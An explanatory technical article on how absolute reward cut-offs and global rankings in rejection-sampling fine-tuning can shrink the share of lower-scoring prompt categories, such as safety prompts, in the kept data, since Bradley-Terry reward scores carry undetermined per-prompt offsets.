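# Absolute reward cut-offs in rejection sampling and data filtering, and how they skew prompt categories

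## How are reward scores used to choose training data?

An absolute reward cut-off is a fixed score that language model developers use to choose training texts. A separate model, the reward model, scores each candidate text, and the developers keep only those above the cut-off, whatever their subject. But reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so their scores on different questions may not be on the same scale. A cut-off can therefore remove much of the training data on a subject even when the answers are good.

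A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows. The user's text is the prompt, and the model's text is the response. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples that show the behavior they want. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, each example is a prompt with a response worth imitating. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make it more likely to produce that response. The model is therefore trained more on subjects that make up more of the set.

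Developers often sort prompts into categories by subject or task. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists prompts under categories such as chat, mathematics, coding, science and safety. Safety accounts for 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts for a later stage of training on preferences (about 10%). *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports a far smaller share, with 2,000 safety samples compared with 1.5 million in mathematics and 5 million multilingual ones.

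A safety prompt is a prompt where the right response may be to refuse, warn or redirect, though many such prompts deserve an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a polite refusal that offers alternatives. One of its examples is a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could come from someone who puts on fireworks displays.

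The running example is a pool of 1,000 prompts. Of these, 900 are ordinary requests, such as how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt or sort a list in Python. The other 100 are safety prompts, the same 10% share as in Olmo 3's preference data.

### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a reward model as one that gives preferable responses to the same prompt higher scores. The definition doesn't cover how scores compare between responses to different prompts.

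That restriction follows from the training data, which consist of comparisons. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Other developers use an AI model as the judge. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so no human or AI judge compares a good answer about wine stains with a good answer to a safety prompt.

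To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap gives more confidence. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives the training objective from this formula. The aim is to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of the following loss over all pairs:

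loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

Suppose a labeler prefers step-by-step instructions for the wine stain to a response that only recommends a dry cleaner, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.0 respectively. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to widen the gap in favor of the preferred response. At a gap of 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 1.0, because the formula depends only on the difference.

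A score therefore has no natural zero. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trained two reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons. To bring the language model's average starting score to roughly zero, it subtracted 4.82 from one reward model's scores and 14.4 from the other's. A raw score of 10 would have been above the starting average on the first and below it on the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly advises against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Among other tests, it recommends checking how often the reward model scores the better response higher in pairs it has not seen. The larger RAFT reward model agreed with the human choice in about 82% of some 6,000 such pairs, and the smaller in about 76%.

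The single number also has to cover everything a judge cares about. A response can be safe but unhelpful, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the need to trade off such qualities within one score as a limitation of the Bradley-Terry approach. This conflict presumably arises much more often among the 100 safety prompts than among questions about laundry. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its Llama 2 chat models because, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the tension between the two aims might confuse a single model.

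### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Developers can use a reward model to produce new training data from the language model's own output. The most direct method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Lambert calls "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in this part of training. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from an easier distribution when the desired one is hard to sample directly, then rejecting the draws that fail a test. Here the current model's output is the easier distribution, and the test is based on the reward model's scores.

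The loop starts when developers choose the prompts, which in the running example are the pool of 1,000. They can reuse prompts from an earlier stage of fine-tuning, although Lambert warns that this can lead to overfitting, where a model learns the particular examples too closely. Next, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, sampling with some randomness so that they differ. Eight per prompt make 8,000 responses. The reward model scores all of them, and developers use a selection rule to choose which to keep. They then fine-tune the language model on the kept responses, with the same loss as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They can then repeat the loop with the improved model.

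*C2* (2026), a paper on a new type of reward model, sampled eight responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on those picks. The fine-tuned model reached a win rate of 42.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, when the paper's own reward model picked the responses, and 39.9% when a rival reward model did. Lambert's companion code sets up a stricter check by comparing reward-based selection with random selection from the same responses, on the view that a reward model that cannot beat chance adds no useful signal.

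Meta trained successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model. In each round, it sampled responses from the newest version, scored them with the best reward model available and kept the top response to each prompt. Up to the third version, the training data came only from the round just before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines in poems, so Meta then mixed in top responses from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem. The evidence is thin because Meta noticed the decline by reading outputs and gave no figures. Still, the episode suggests that a model can lose a skill while its average score goes up, and that the choice of fine-tuning examples can be the cause.

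Best-of-n sampling, a method closely related to rejection sampling, generates n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Each round of Llama 2's loop contained a best-of-n step, but the term more often refers to selecting the response a user sees when they ask a question. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two procedures by whether the highest-scoring response is used for fine-tuning, which happens only in rejection sampling. Best-of-n at answer time leaves the model's weights unchanged, which is why *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats it as a way to use more computation on an answer and not as a kind of training. The extra computation is needed for every question, and each additional response brings less benefit. Dong and colleagues describe their version of the loop as training a model to imitate its own best-of-n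 output, so that a single response comes closer to the quality previously obtained by choosing from n.

### Selecting within a prompt or across the pool

Developers can choose from the 8,000 scored responses in two ways. Within-prompt selection compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, usually through best-of-n. Cross-prompt selection compares all the scores in the pool with one another. Developers can do this with a global ranking, where they sort the whole pool and keep a fixed number from the top, or with an absolute cut-off. Lambert illustrates within-prompt selection and global ranking with a table of scores for five prompts with four responses each. Suppose prompts 1 to 4 are ordinary requests from the pool and prompt 5 is a safety prompt.

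| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Best response per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 (ordinary) | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 (ordinary) | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 (ordinary) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 (safety) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep five responses, and four of the five are the same. The global ranking keeps a second response to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. An absolute cut-off of 0.65 would keep the same five responses as the global ranking. Both methods are forms of cross-prompt selection, but a ranking fixes the number of responses kept, while a cut-off fixes the minimum score and lets the number vary. Developers can also take the best response to each prompt and then drop any that score below a cut-off. This is still cross-prompt selection,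 and at 0.65 it would also remove prompt 5.

Cross-prompt selection can discard all eight responses to a prompt if they are all bad, whereas within-prompt selection still keeps one, and the model trains on it. Dong and colleagues considered a global ranking for RAFT and noted that it uses samples more efficiently when scores on different prompts are comparable. They decided against it as their main method because they considered comparison across prompts "meaningless" for reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons. Jacobson and colleagues likewise hold that raw scores from such models are not comparable across prompts.

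Taking the best response to each prompt keeps every prompt, so the kept data has the same mix of topics as the pool. Selecting responses by comparing scores across prompts can leave low-scoring topics underrepresented, even when their responses are just as good as those on high-scoring topics.

The retention rate is the fraction of a pool, or of one category in it, that a filter keeps. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), which fine-tuned an image generator, kept only samples that scored at least 0.5. This left 204,181 of 357,300 samples, a retention rate of 57.1%. Category skew is the difference between a category's share of the kept data and its share of the original pool.

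In the running example, 7,200 of the 8,000 responses are to ordinary requests and 800 are to safety prompts. The last row of the table below uses invented figures for a global ranking in which responses to safety prompts score low.

| | Ordinary requests | Safety prompts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 7,200 | 800 | 10% |
| Best response to each prompt | 900 (retention 12.5%) | 100 (retention 12.5%) | 10% |
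| Top 1,000 overall | 960 (retention 13.3%) | 40 (retention 5%) | 4% |

The ranking produces a category skew of minus 6 percentage points for safety prompts. The overall retention rate is 12.5% under both rules, so a developer who logs only that number would see no difference between them. The retention rate for ordinary requests rises only from 12.5% to 13.3%, because they already hold 900 places and gain just 60 from safety responses.

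## Why does shifting one prompt's scores leave best-of-n alone but change a global cut?

In the running example, the global ranking kept 5% of the safety responses and 13.3% of the ordinary ones because the safety responses had lower scores. Lower scores don't necessarily mean worse responses. If every response to one prompt scored 5 points lower, the reward model would fit its training comparisons exactly as well and best-of-n would pick the same response, but a global ranking or an absolute cut-off might drop all of that prompt's responses.

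A per-prompt offset is an amount added equally to the scores of all responses to one prompt. It can be positive or negative, and it can differ between prompts.

### Why training leaves the offset undetermined

Write c(x) for the offset of prompt x. It depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the shifted score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two responses to the same prompt, the offset cancels:

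r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same for every pair. The average loss over the training set is therefore also unchanged, whatever value c takes on each prompt.

If the two responses about the wine stain score 2.0 and 1.0, and two responses to a safety prompt also score 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 on each pair. Subtracting 5 from both safety scores makes them −3.0 and −4.0 and leaves the loss unchanged, but the rejected answer about wine now scores 4 points above the preferred answer to the safety prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would mean a 98% chance that a judge prefers the poor laundry advice to the good safety response, although no judge in the training data made such a comparison.

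The usual test of a reward model, accuracy on unseen pairs, can't detect the shift either. It depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, so adding any set of per-prompt offsets would leave the accuracy of both RAFT reward models unchanged.

Ranking more than two responses doesn't determine a prompt's offset either. When labelers rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, developers can use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It gives response y a probability of coming first equal to exp(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the candidates. Adding an offset c(x) to every candidate's reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c(x)), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves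 this result. The paper treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and describes the ambiguity as well known.

Suppose a simplified reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, one of which is 1 if the prompt mentions explosives and 0 otherwise. Both responses in a pair have the same value for this feature, so its weight cancels from the loss and training never adjusts it. If the weight starts at −0.8, it lowers the score of every response to a prompt about explosives by 0.8 throughout training. In real reward models the weights interact, so training on other features can move the offsets as a side effect, but the loss on each pair doesn't depend on the offsets.

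An offset can also come from something that all the responses to a prompt share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the proof holds for any amount that is constant across those responses, even if it depends on their content. If both responses in a pair are refusals, the effect of refusing on the score cancels. Only pairs with one refusal and one answer give the reward model direct evidence about how to score refusals.

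Undetermined offsets may still follow a pattern. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt's text predicts the average score of its responses. They took 1,000 prompts from each of four categories (chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding) and sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models. Three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored the responses. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the average scores from a numerical summary of each prompt's text, using half of the prompts for fitting and the other half for testing. For one of the reward models, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Within single categories, it explained 19% to 50%.

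Hasanaliyev and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the loss allows an arbitrary value for each prompt. They speculate that reward models may settle on a single scale because they start as pretrained language models and see many prompts with only a few responses each. They also speculate that some kinds of response, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt.

Offsets that are predictable from the text of the prompt can skew a category because they can move all of it in the same direction. If offsets were independent from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, the average offset over 100 safety prompts would typically be only about 0.1 from the overall mean. The experiment can't separate offsets from quality, though, because language models also answer some kinds of prompt better than others.

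### How ratings fix the offset

Some developers train reward models on ratings instead of comparisons. A rater gives each response a number, and the reward model learns to predict it. The usual loss is the squared difference between the score r and the rating h, and adding an offset to r does change this loss.

Take n responses to one prompt and write eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ for the error on response j, with ē for the average error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

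(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

The sum on the right measures errors in the spacing of responses within the prompt, and ē² measures how far the prompt's average score is from its average rating. Adding c to every score raises each error and the average error by c, so the sum stays the same and ē² becomes (ē + c)². This is smallest when c = −ē, which makes the average score equal to the average rating.

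Suppose raters gave the two wine responses 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave the same ratings to the two safety responses. The reward model scores the wine responses 2.0 and 1.0 and the safety responses −3.0 and −4.0. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both pairs because the scores in each pair differ by 1. Under squared error, the wine responses have a loss of 0 and the safety responses have a loss of 25, entirely because their average score is 5 too low. Training on squared error will push the safety scores up by 5.

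Scores are therefore only as comparable across prompts as the ratings are. If a rater gives the best answer in each batch a 4, even when the whole batch is poor, the average rating is nearly the same for every prompt. The loss then fixes the offset at a value that doesn't reflect which prompts have better answers. For new prompts, the reward model also has to predict the offset without any ratings to fit.

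Standard benchmarks give developers little reason to prefer one loss over the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best reward models trained with each loss scored 92.7 and 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7, but the comparison stage has no term that keeps each prompt's offset at the value learned from ratings.

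Comparing responses to different prompts would constrain the offsets, because c(x₁) − c(x₂) doesn't cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses to share a prompt.

Developers can also fix each prompt's offset by convention. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* picks one reward function from each set of equivalent ones by requiring that, for every prompt, the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over a reference model's responses equal 1. Here β is a constant that controls how far training can move the model from that reference. Equal scores on different prompts still need not mean equal quality, because a prompt that the reference model always answers badly gets the same average as one it always answers well.

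### What each selection rule does with an offset

In best-of-n, an offset raises or lowers all n scores together, so the same response still scores highest. The offset also makes no difference when you keep the top two, or the top quarter, of the responses to each prompt. Nor does it affect a comparison of two language models on the same prompts with the same reward model, because each prompt's offset is the same whichever model answers it. Hasanaliyev and colleagues relied on this when they used predicted scores to send each prompt to the most suitable of several language models.

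Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* gives scores for responses to five prompts. When all the responses are ranked together, none of the top five belongs to prompt 5, the safety prompt in the version above. Suppose another reward model gives the same scores, except that every response to prompt 5 scores 0.25 higher.

| Prompt | Original scores | Scores after the shift | Best response, before and after | Places in top five before | Places in top five after |
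|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | unchanged | first | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (ordinary) | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | unchanged | second | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (ordinary) | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | unchanged | first | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (ordinary) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | unchanged | third | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (safety) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.85 | fourth | 0 | 2 |

Two of the top five responses now come from prompt 5 and none from prompt 1, although prompt 1's scores haven't changed. Both reward models would fit any set of same-prompt comparisons equally well, so the training data can't show which top five is right. Prompt 5 has one response in the top five once the offset exceeds 0.1, two above 0.2, three above 0.4 and all four above 0.5, when the only other response left is from prompt 3. The best response to each prompt is the same at every offset.

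Offsets affect a global ranking only through the differences between them. Adding 10 to every score in the pool doesn't change the order. Neither does applying the same increasing function to every score, such as σ, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. Prompt 5 would still be missing from the original top five, even though the squeezed scores may look as if they share a common scale.

An absolute cut-off works differently. A response passes a cut-off T if r(x, y) + c(x) is at least T, which is the same as requiring

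r(x, y) ≥ T − c(x).

Each prompt in effect has its own cut-off. With T at 0.65 and an offset of 0.25, responses to prompt 5 need an original score of only 0.40, and three of the four pass. Responses to the other prompts still need 0.65, and the same five pass as before, so the filter now keeps eight. A prompt with a high offset adds to the kept data without removing responses to other prompts, although it reduces their share. If the filter instead keeps a fixed number of top-ranked responses, the added ones displace responses to other prompts.

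Shifting every prompt's scores by the same constant also changes which responses pass an absolute cut-off, although it doesn't affect a global ranking. The constants that Dong and colleagues subtracted from the RAFT scores would have this effect. So a developer who retrains the reward model between rounds can't assume that the old cut-off is still as strict.

When developers apply a cut-off to the best response to each prompt, the offset can't change which response scores highest, but it can change whether that response is kept. With a cut-off of 0.65, the best response to prompt 5 fails at its original score of 0.6 but passes when the offset raises the score to 0.85. Taking one response per prompt limits a prompt with a very high offset to one example, but a prompt with a very low offset still contributes none.

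Developers can also set a cut-off on the gap between two scores. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, used this rule to build pairs for preference training. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and kept a pair if

σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / τ) > η.

Here η is the threshold and τ is the temperature, which rescales the gap. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the better response must lead by more than ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 points. The offset cancels in the gap, so it doesn't change which pairs pass the threshold.

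The rule is still sensitive to spread, meaning how far apart a prompt's scores are. Suppose four responses to the wine question score 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, while four responses to a safety prompt score 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. Each prompt has six possible pairs. Three of the wine pairs have a gap above 1.73 and none of the safety pairs do, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores would not change these counts.

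In an experiment by Khaki and colleagues, the spread of reward scores strongly affected how many pairs they obtained. They applied two reward models of the same size to 12,193 prompts from WebGPT, a dataset of questions that call for long answers. One model was trained on several preference datasets and the other on WebGPT comparisons alone. The model trained on several datasets spread its scores more widely.

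| Threshold η (τ = 1) | Gap required | Pairs kept, wider spread | Pairs kept, narrower spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 70,510 | 29,698 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 33,755 | 11,458 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 12,611 | 3,449 |

At the strictest threshold, the reward model with the narrower score spread yielded 3,449 pairs from 12,193 prompts, so at least 8,744 prompts (72%) produced no pairs. The table compares two reward models on the same prompts, but the same arithmetic applies when a single reward model spreads its scores more on some categories than on others.

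The training data constrains the spread of a prompt's scores, but not their offset. If 95% of judges prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of 2.94 points, while a 60% majority implies only 0.41. A cut-off on the gap therefore favors prompts where judges would agree, and categories where they disagree will lose pairs. Safety prompts could be such a category, since judges have to weigh helpfulness against possible harm. The RS-DPO experiments don't test this, because they used WebGPT and only the helpfulness part of an Anthropic dataset. The predicted probabilities can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues found that the smaller RAFT reward model was overconfident when it predicted high probabilities. With such a model, a threshold of 0.85 would admit pairs on which judges agree less than 85% of the time.

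A simpler alternative is to pair the best response to each prompt with the worst, which keeps one pair per prompt and so preserves the mix of topics. On the Anthropic prompts, this gave a score of 5.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, compared with 5.49 for the gap cut at η = 0.85. But the gap cut supplied 32,640 pairs, while best-worst pairing supplied 10,300. When Khaki and colleagues reduced a gap-cut dataset (at η = 0.90) to 10,300 pairs, it scored 5.37. Most of the advantage at η = 0.85 may therefore come from having more pairs.

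The next table sets the rules side by side. "Stretching" means moving a prompt's scores further from their average without changing their order.

| Selection rule | Shift one prompt's scores | Shift all scores equally | Stretch one prompt's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, or top k, per prompt | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Cut-off on the gap between two responses to one prompt | no effect | no effect | can add pairs |
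| Global ranking | can change places for every prompt | no effect | can change places for every prompt |
| Absolute cut-off | can change what that prompt keeps | can change what every prompt keeps | can change what that prompt keeps |
| Best-of-n, then absolute cut-off | same winner, which may enter or drop out | same winners, which may enter or drop out | same winner, which may enter |

Lambert shows that taking the best response for each prompt and taking the top response overall are the same operation when the pool has only one prompt. The choice between them matters once the pool has two or more prompts.

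### RAFT's local and global rankings

The main version of RAFT selects responses within each prompt, which Dong and colleagues call local ranking. RAFT aims to maximize the average score over all prompts. If the language model were flexible enough to learn the best response to every prompt, developers could maximize each prompt's score separately, and an offset to one prompt's scores would never change the solution.

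In the global version, described in an appendix, the language model writes one response to each prompt, and the developers keep the highest-scoring 1/K of the whole batch. With K = 8, a batch of 8,000 prompts would yield 1,000 training examples, as many as best-of-8 yields from 1,000 prompts. No two responses in the batch share a prompt, so every comparison between responses includes the difference between their prompts' offsets.

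Dong and colleagues didn't measure how much more efficiently the global version uses samples. A global ranking always gives the highest possible average score for a given pool and number of responses kept. In Lambert's table, the top five responses overall average 0.78, and the five best-per-prompt responses average 0.76.

That higher average score is weak evidence of better quality. After prompt 5's scores shift by 0.25, the top five average 0.82, although the responses themselves are unchanged. A developer who judges a filter by the average score of the data it keeps will always prefer the global ranking, even when scores aren't comparable across prompts.

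Lambert's companion code, which trains on mathematics problems, compares each rule with its own random-selection control. This is a better test, but it can mix two effects. For best-per-prompt selection, both training sets cover the same problems, so any difference in results comes from the responses. For the global ranking, the reward model also influences which problems the training set contains, so a gain over random selection could come from better answers or from a more useful choice of problems.

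Dong and colleagues also tested how RAFT copes with faulty scores. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning method for language models. PPO makes a response more likely if it scores above the level that a second network, the critic, expects for that prompt, and less likely if it scores below. The experiment used RAFT with 32 responses per prompt and added noise to the scores in three ways:

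- Every score received random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- Each prompt had a 20% chance of being affected. If it was, the researchers drew a bias of −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 or 1 and added noise centered on that bias to all its responses.
- Each response separately had a 20% chance of receiving noise with such a bias.

The prompt-level design imitates a system with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety that sometimes sends a prompt to the wrong one. The biases were not trivial compared with RAFT's gain in the main experiment, where it raised the language model's average score by about 1.5 points, from 0.77 to 2.29.

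With noise, PPO learned much more slowly and reached a lower score when measured without the noise. When the noise was biased, PPO also settled on a different final model. RAFT stayed close to its noise-free result and performed well under prompt-level bias. Dong and colleagues present these results as training curves and call them initial evidence.

PPO's difficulty may seem to conflict with the mathematics, because an offset doesn't change the best possible outcome of reinforcement learning either. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof for the usual objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes departures from a reference model. The ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to

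π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model. An offset multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to a prompt, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to 1.

PPO can struggle to reach that ideal because it learns from sampled responses, and in this experiment it sampled only one per prompt. If a response scores 1 point higher because of the prompt's offset, PPO will treat it as better unless the critic has learned to predict the extra point. The same paper notes that leaving such prompt-level terms in the reward can make the updates erratic, and that the critic needed to remove them can be hard to train. RAFT avoids the problem by comparing 32 responses that all have the same offset.

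The experiment is weaker evidence about offsets than it appears. PPO used one response per prompt, which made the prompt-level and response-level designs identical, so its results can't isolate the effect of prompt-level bias. For RAFT, a pure offset mathematically can't change the result, so the test could measure only the effect of the accompanying random noise. The biases would have affected which prompts the model trained on under the global version of RAFT, but Dong and colleagues didn't run that version under the same conditions.

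## How far can a score gap between categories skew the kept data?

How much the kept data is skewed depends on the gap between two categories' average scores, relative to the spread of scores within each category. The calculations below use an invented pool to show how the loss grows with that gap. The gaps are illustrative and are not estimates for any real reward model.

As in the running example, 90% of the pool comes from ordinary requests and 10% from safety prompts. Scores within each category are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for ordinary requests and −d for safety prompts, so d is the gap in standard deviations. The responses are equally good in both categories, so the whole gap is an offset.

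### One cut for two categories

If developers keep every response that scores at least t, a category's retention rate is

1 − Φ((t − mean) / sd),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z. This gives 1 − Φ(t) for ordinary requests and 1 − Φ(t + d) for safety prompts. To keep 30% of the whole pool, t has to satisfy

0.9 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.1 × [1 − Φ(t + d)] = 0.30.

With no gap, t is 0.524. With d = 1, the same cut would keep only 27.6% of the pool, because fewer safety responses reach it. Lowering t to 0.453 brings the total back to 30%. The cut then keeps 1 − Φ(0.453) = 32.5% of responses to ordinary requests and 1 − Φ(1.453) = 7.3% of responses to safety prompts. The safety share of the kept data is 0.1 × 0.073 / 0.30, or about 2.4%.

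The last column below applies these rates to the 8,000 responses of the running example, of which the filter keeps 2,400.

| Gap d | Cut t | Ordinary retention | Safety retention | Safety share of kept data | Safety responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 10% | 240 |
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 31.5% | 16.3% | 5.4% | 131 |
| 1 | 0.453 | 32.5% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 58 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 33.3% | 0.7% | 0.25% | 6 |

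A gap of half a standard deviation removes almost half of the safety share, and a gap of 2 standard deviations removes nearly all of it. Retention of ordinary prompts hardly changes. The earlier global-ranking example, which left a safety share of 4%, corresponds to a gap of about 0.53 standard deviations.

The loss is so steep because the density of a normal distribution falls quickly away from its average. At a score of x, the density of safety responses is e^(−dx − d²/2) times the density of ordinary ones. With d = 1, this factor is 0.37 at a score of 0.5 and 0.08 at a score of 2. A stricter cut therefore skews the mix more for the same gap.

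### Best-of-16 before the cut

Developers may first pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt and then keep the top 30% of those. In the illustration, more safety prompts are lost with the first step than without it, even though offsets don't affect that step.

A winner falls below t only if all 16 responses do, which has probability Φ(t)^16 for an ordinary request. The condition for keeping 30% of the winners becomes

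0.9 × [1 − Φ(t)^16] + 0.1 × [1 − Φ(t + d)^16] = 0.30.

At d = 1, the solution is t = 1.964. For ordinary requests, Φ(1.964) is 0.9752, and its sixteenth power is 0.669, so 33.1% of the winners pass. For safety prompts, Φ(2.964) is 0.9985, and its sixteenth power is 0.976, so 2.4% pass. The safety share of the kept data falls to 0.1 × 0.024 / 0.30, or about 0.8%. Out of 1,000 prompts, the filter keeps 300, including two or three safety prompts on average. The chance that it keeps no safety prompts is roughly 9%.

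Taking the best of 16 responses raises the average score in both categories by about 1.77, so the averages stay 1 point apart. But the best responses' scores vary less than the original scores, because one unusually poor response no longer matters. Their standard deviation is about 0.54, so the gap is now about 1.8 standard deviations wide. This effect grows as developers sample more responses per prompt. The safety share falls from 2.4% with one response to 1.4% with four, 1.0% with eight and 0.8% with 16.

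### A cut-off that stays put

Drawing more samples has the opposite effect when developers fix an absolute cut-off in advance. Each extra response gives a low-scoring prompt another chance to pass, because the cut-off doesn't rise with the scores of the winning responses as a fractional one does.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyze this case. In their analysis, if α is the chance that one answer to a given question passes the cut-off, that question's weight in the kept data is its original weight multiplied by α and divided by the average pass rate. The safety share of 2.4% above follows from the same rule. When developers draw up to m answers and keep the first that passes, α becomes

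1 − (1 − α)^m.

This approaches 1 for every question as m grows, so the kept data approaches the original mix.

In the illustration, 32.5% of ordinary responses and 7.3% of safety responses pass a fixed cut-off of 0.453. With 16 attempts per prompt, 99.8% of ordinary prompts and 70.3% of safety prompts have at least one response that passes. If developers keep one passing response per prompt, the extra attempts raise safety prompts' share of the kept data from 2.4% to 7.3%. If they keep every response that passes, the expected share stays at 2.4% however many they sample.

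Liu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the fine-tuned model's average score over the original mix of questions. Its error term is proportional to the average pass rate divided by the lowest pass rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of kept examples. In the illustration, increasing the number of attempts from one to 16 reduces the ratio of pass rates from 4.1 to 1.4, so developers using a single attempt would need about nine times as many kept examples for an equally strong guarantee.

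A strict cut-off can require many more samples. At the cut-off of 1.964 from the best-of-16 example, an ordinary request needs about 28 responses for an even chance that at least one passes, while a safety prompt needs about 456.

### What happens over several rounds

When rejection-sampling fine-tuning runs for several rounds and developers reuse only the prompts that survived the previous cut, the lower-scoring category's share shrinks further each round. With d = 1, one response per prompt and 30% retention, the first round keeps 300 of the 1,000 prompts, and about seven of those (2.4%) are safety prompts. The second round keeps 90 of the 300, and the safety share falls to about 0.5%, which is less than one prompt on average. A third round would bring the share down to about 0.1%. With best-of-16 before each cut, the share would already be about 0.06% after two rounds.

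Published methods commonly avoid this by going back to the original prompts. For example, Dong and colleagues draw a new batch from the full prompt set for each round of RAFT. In the illustration, the safety share would then be 2.4% in every round if the gap stayed at 1.

Training may widen the gap, though. A model trained on many good answers to ordinary requests and few to safety prompts may improve more on the ordinary requests. If the gap grew from 1 to 1.5, safety prompts' share of the kept data would fall to 0.9%, even with the original prompts.

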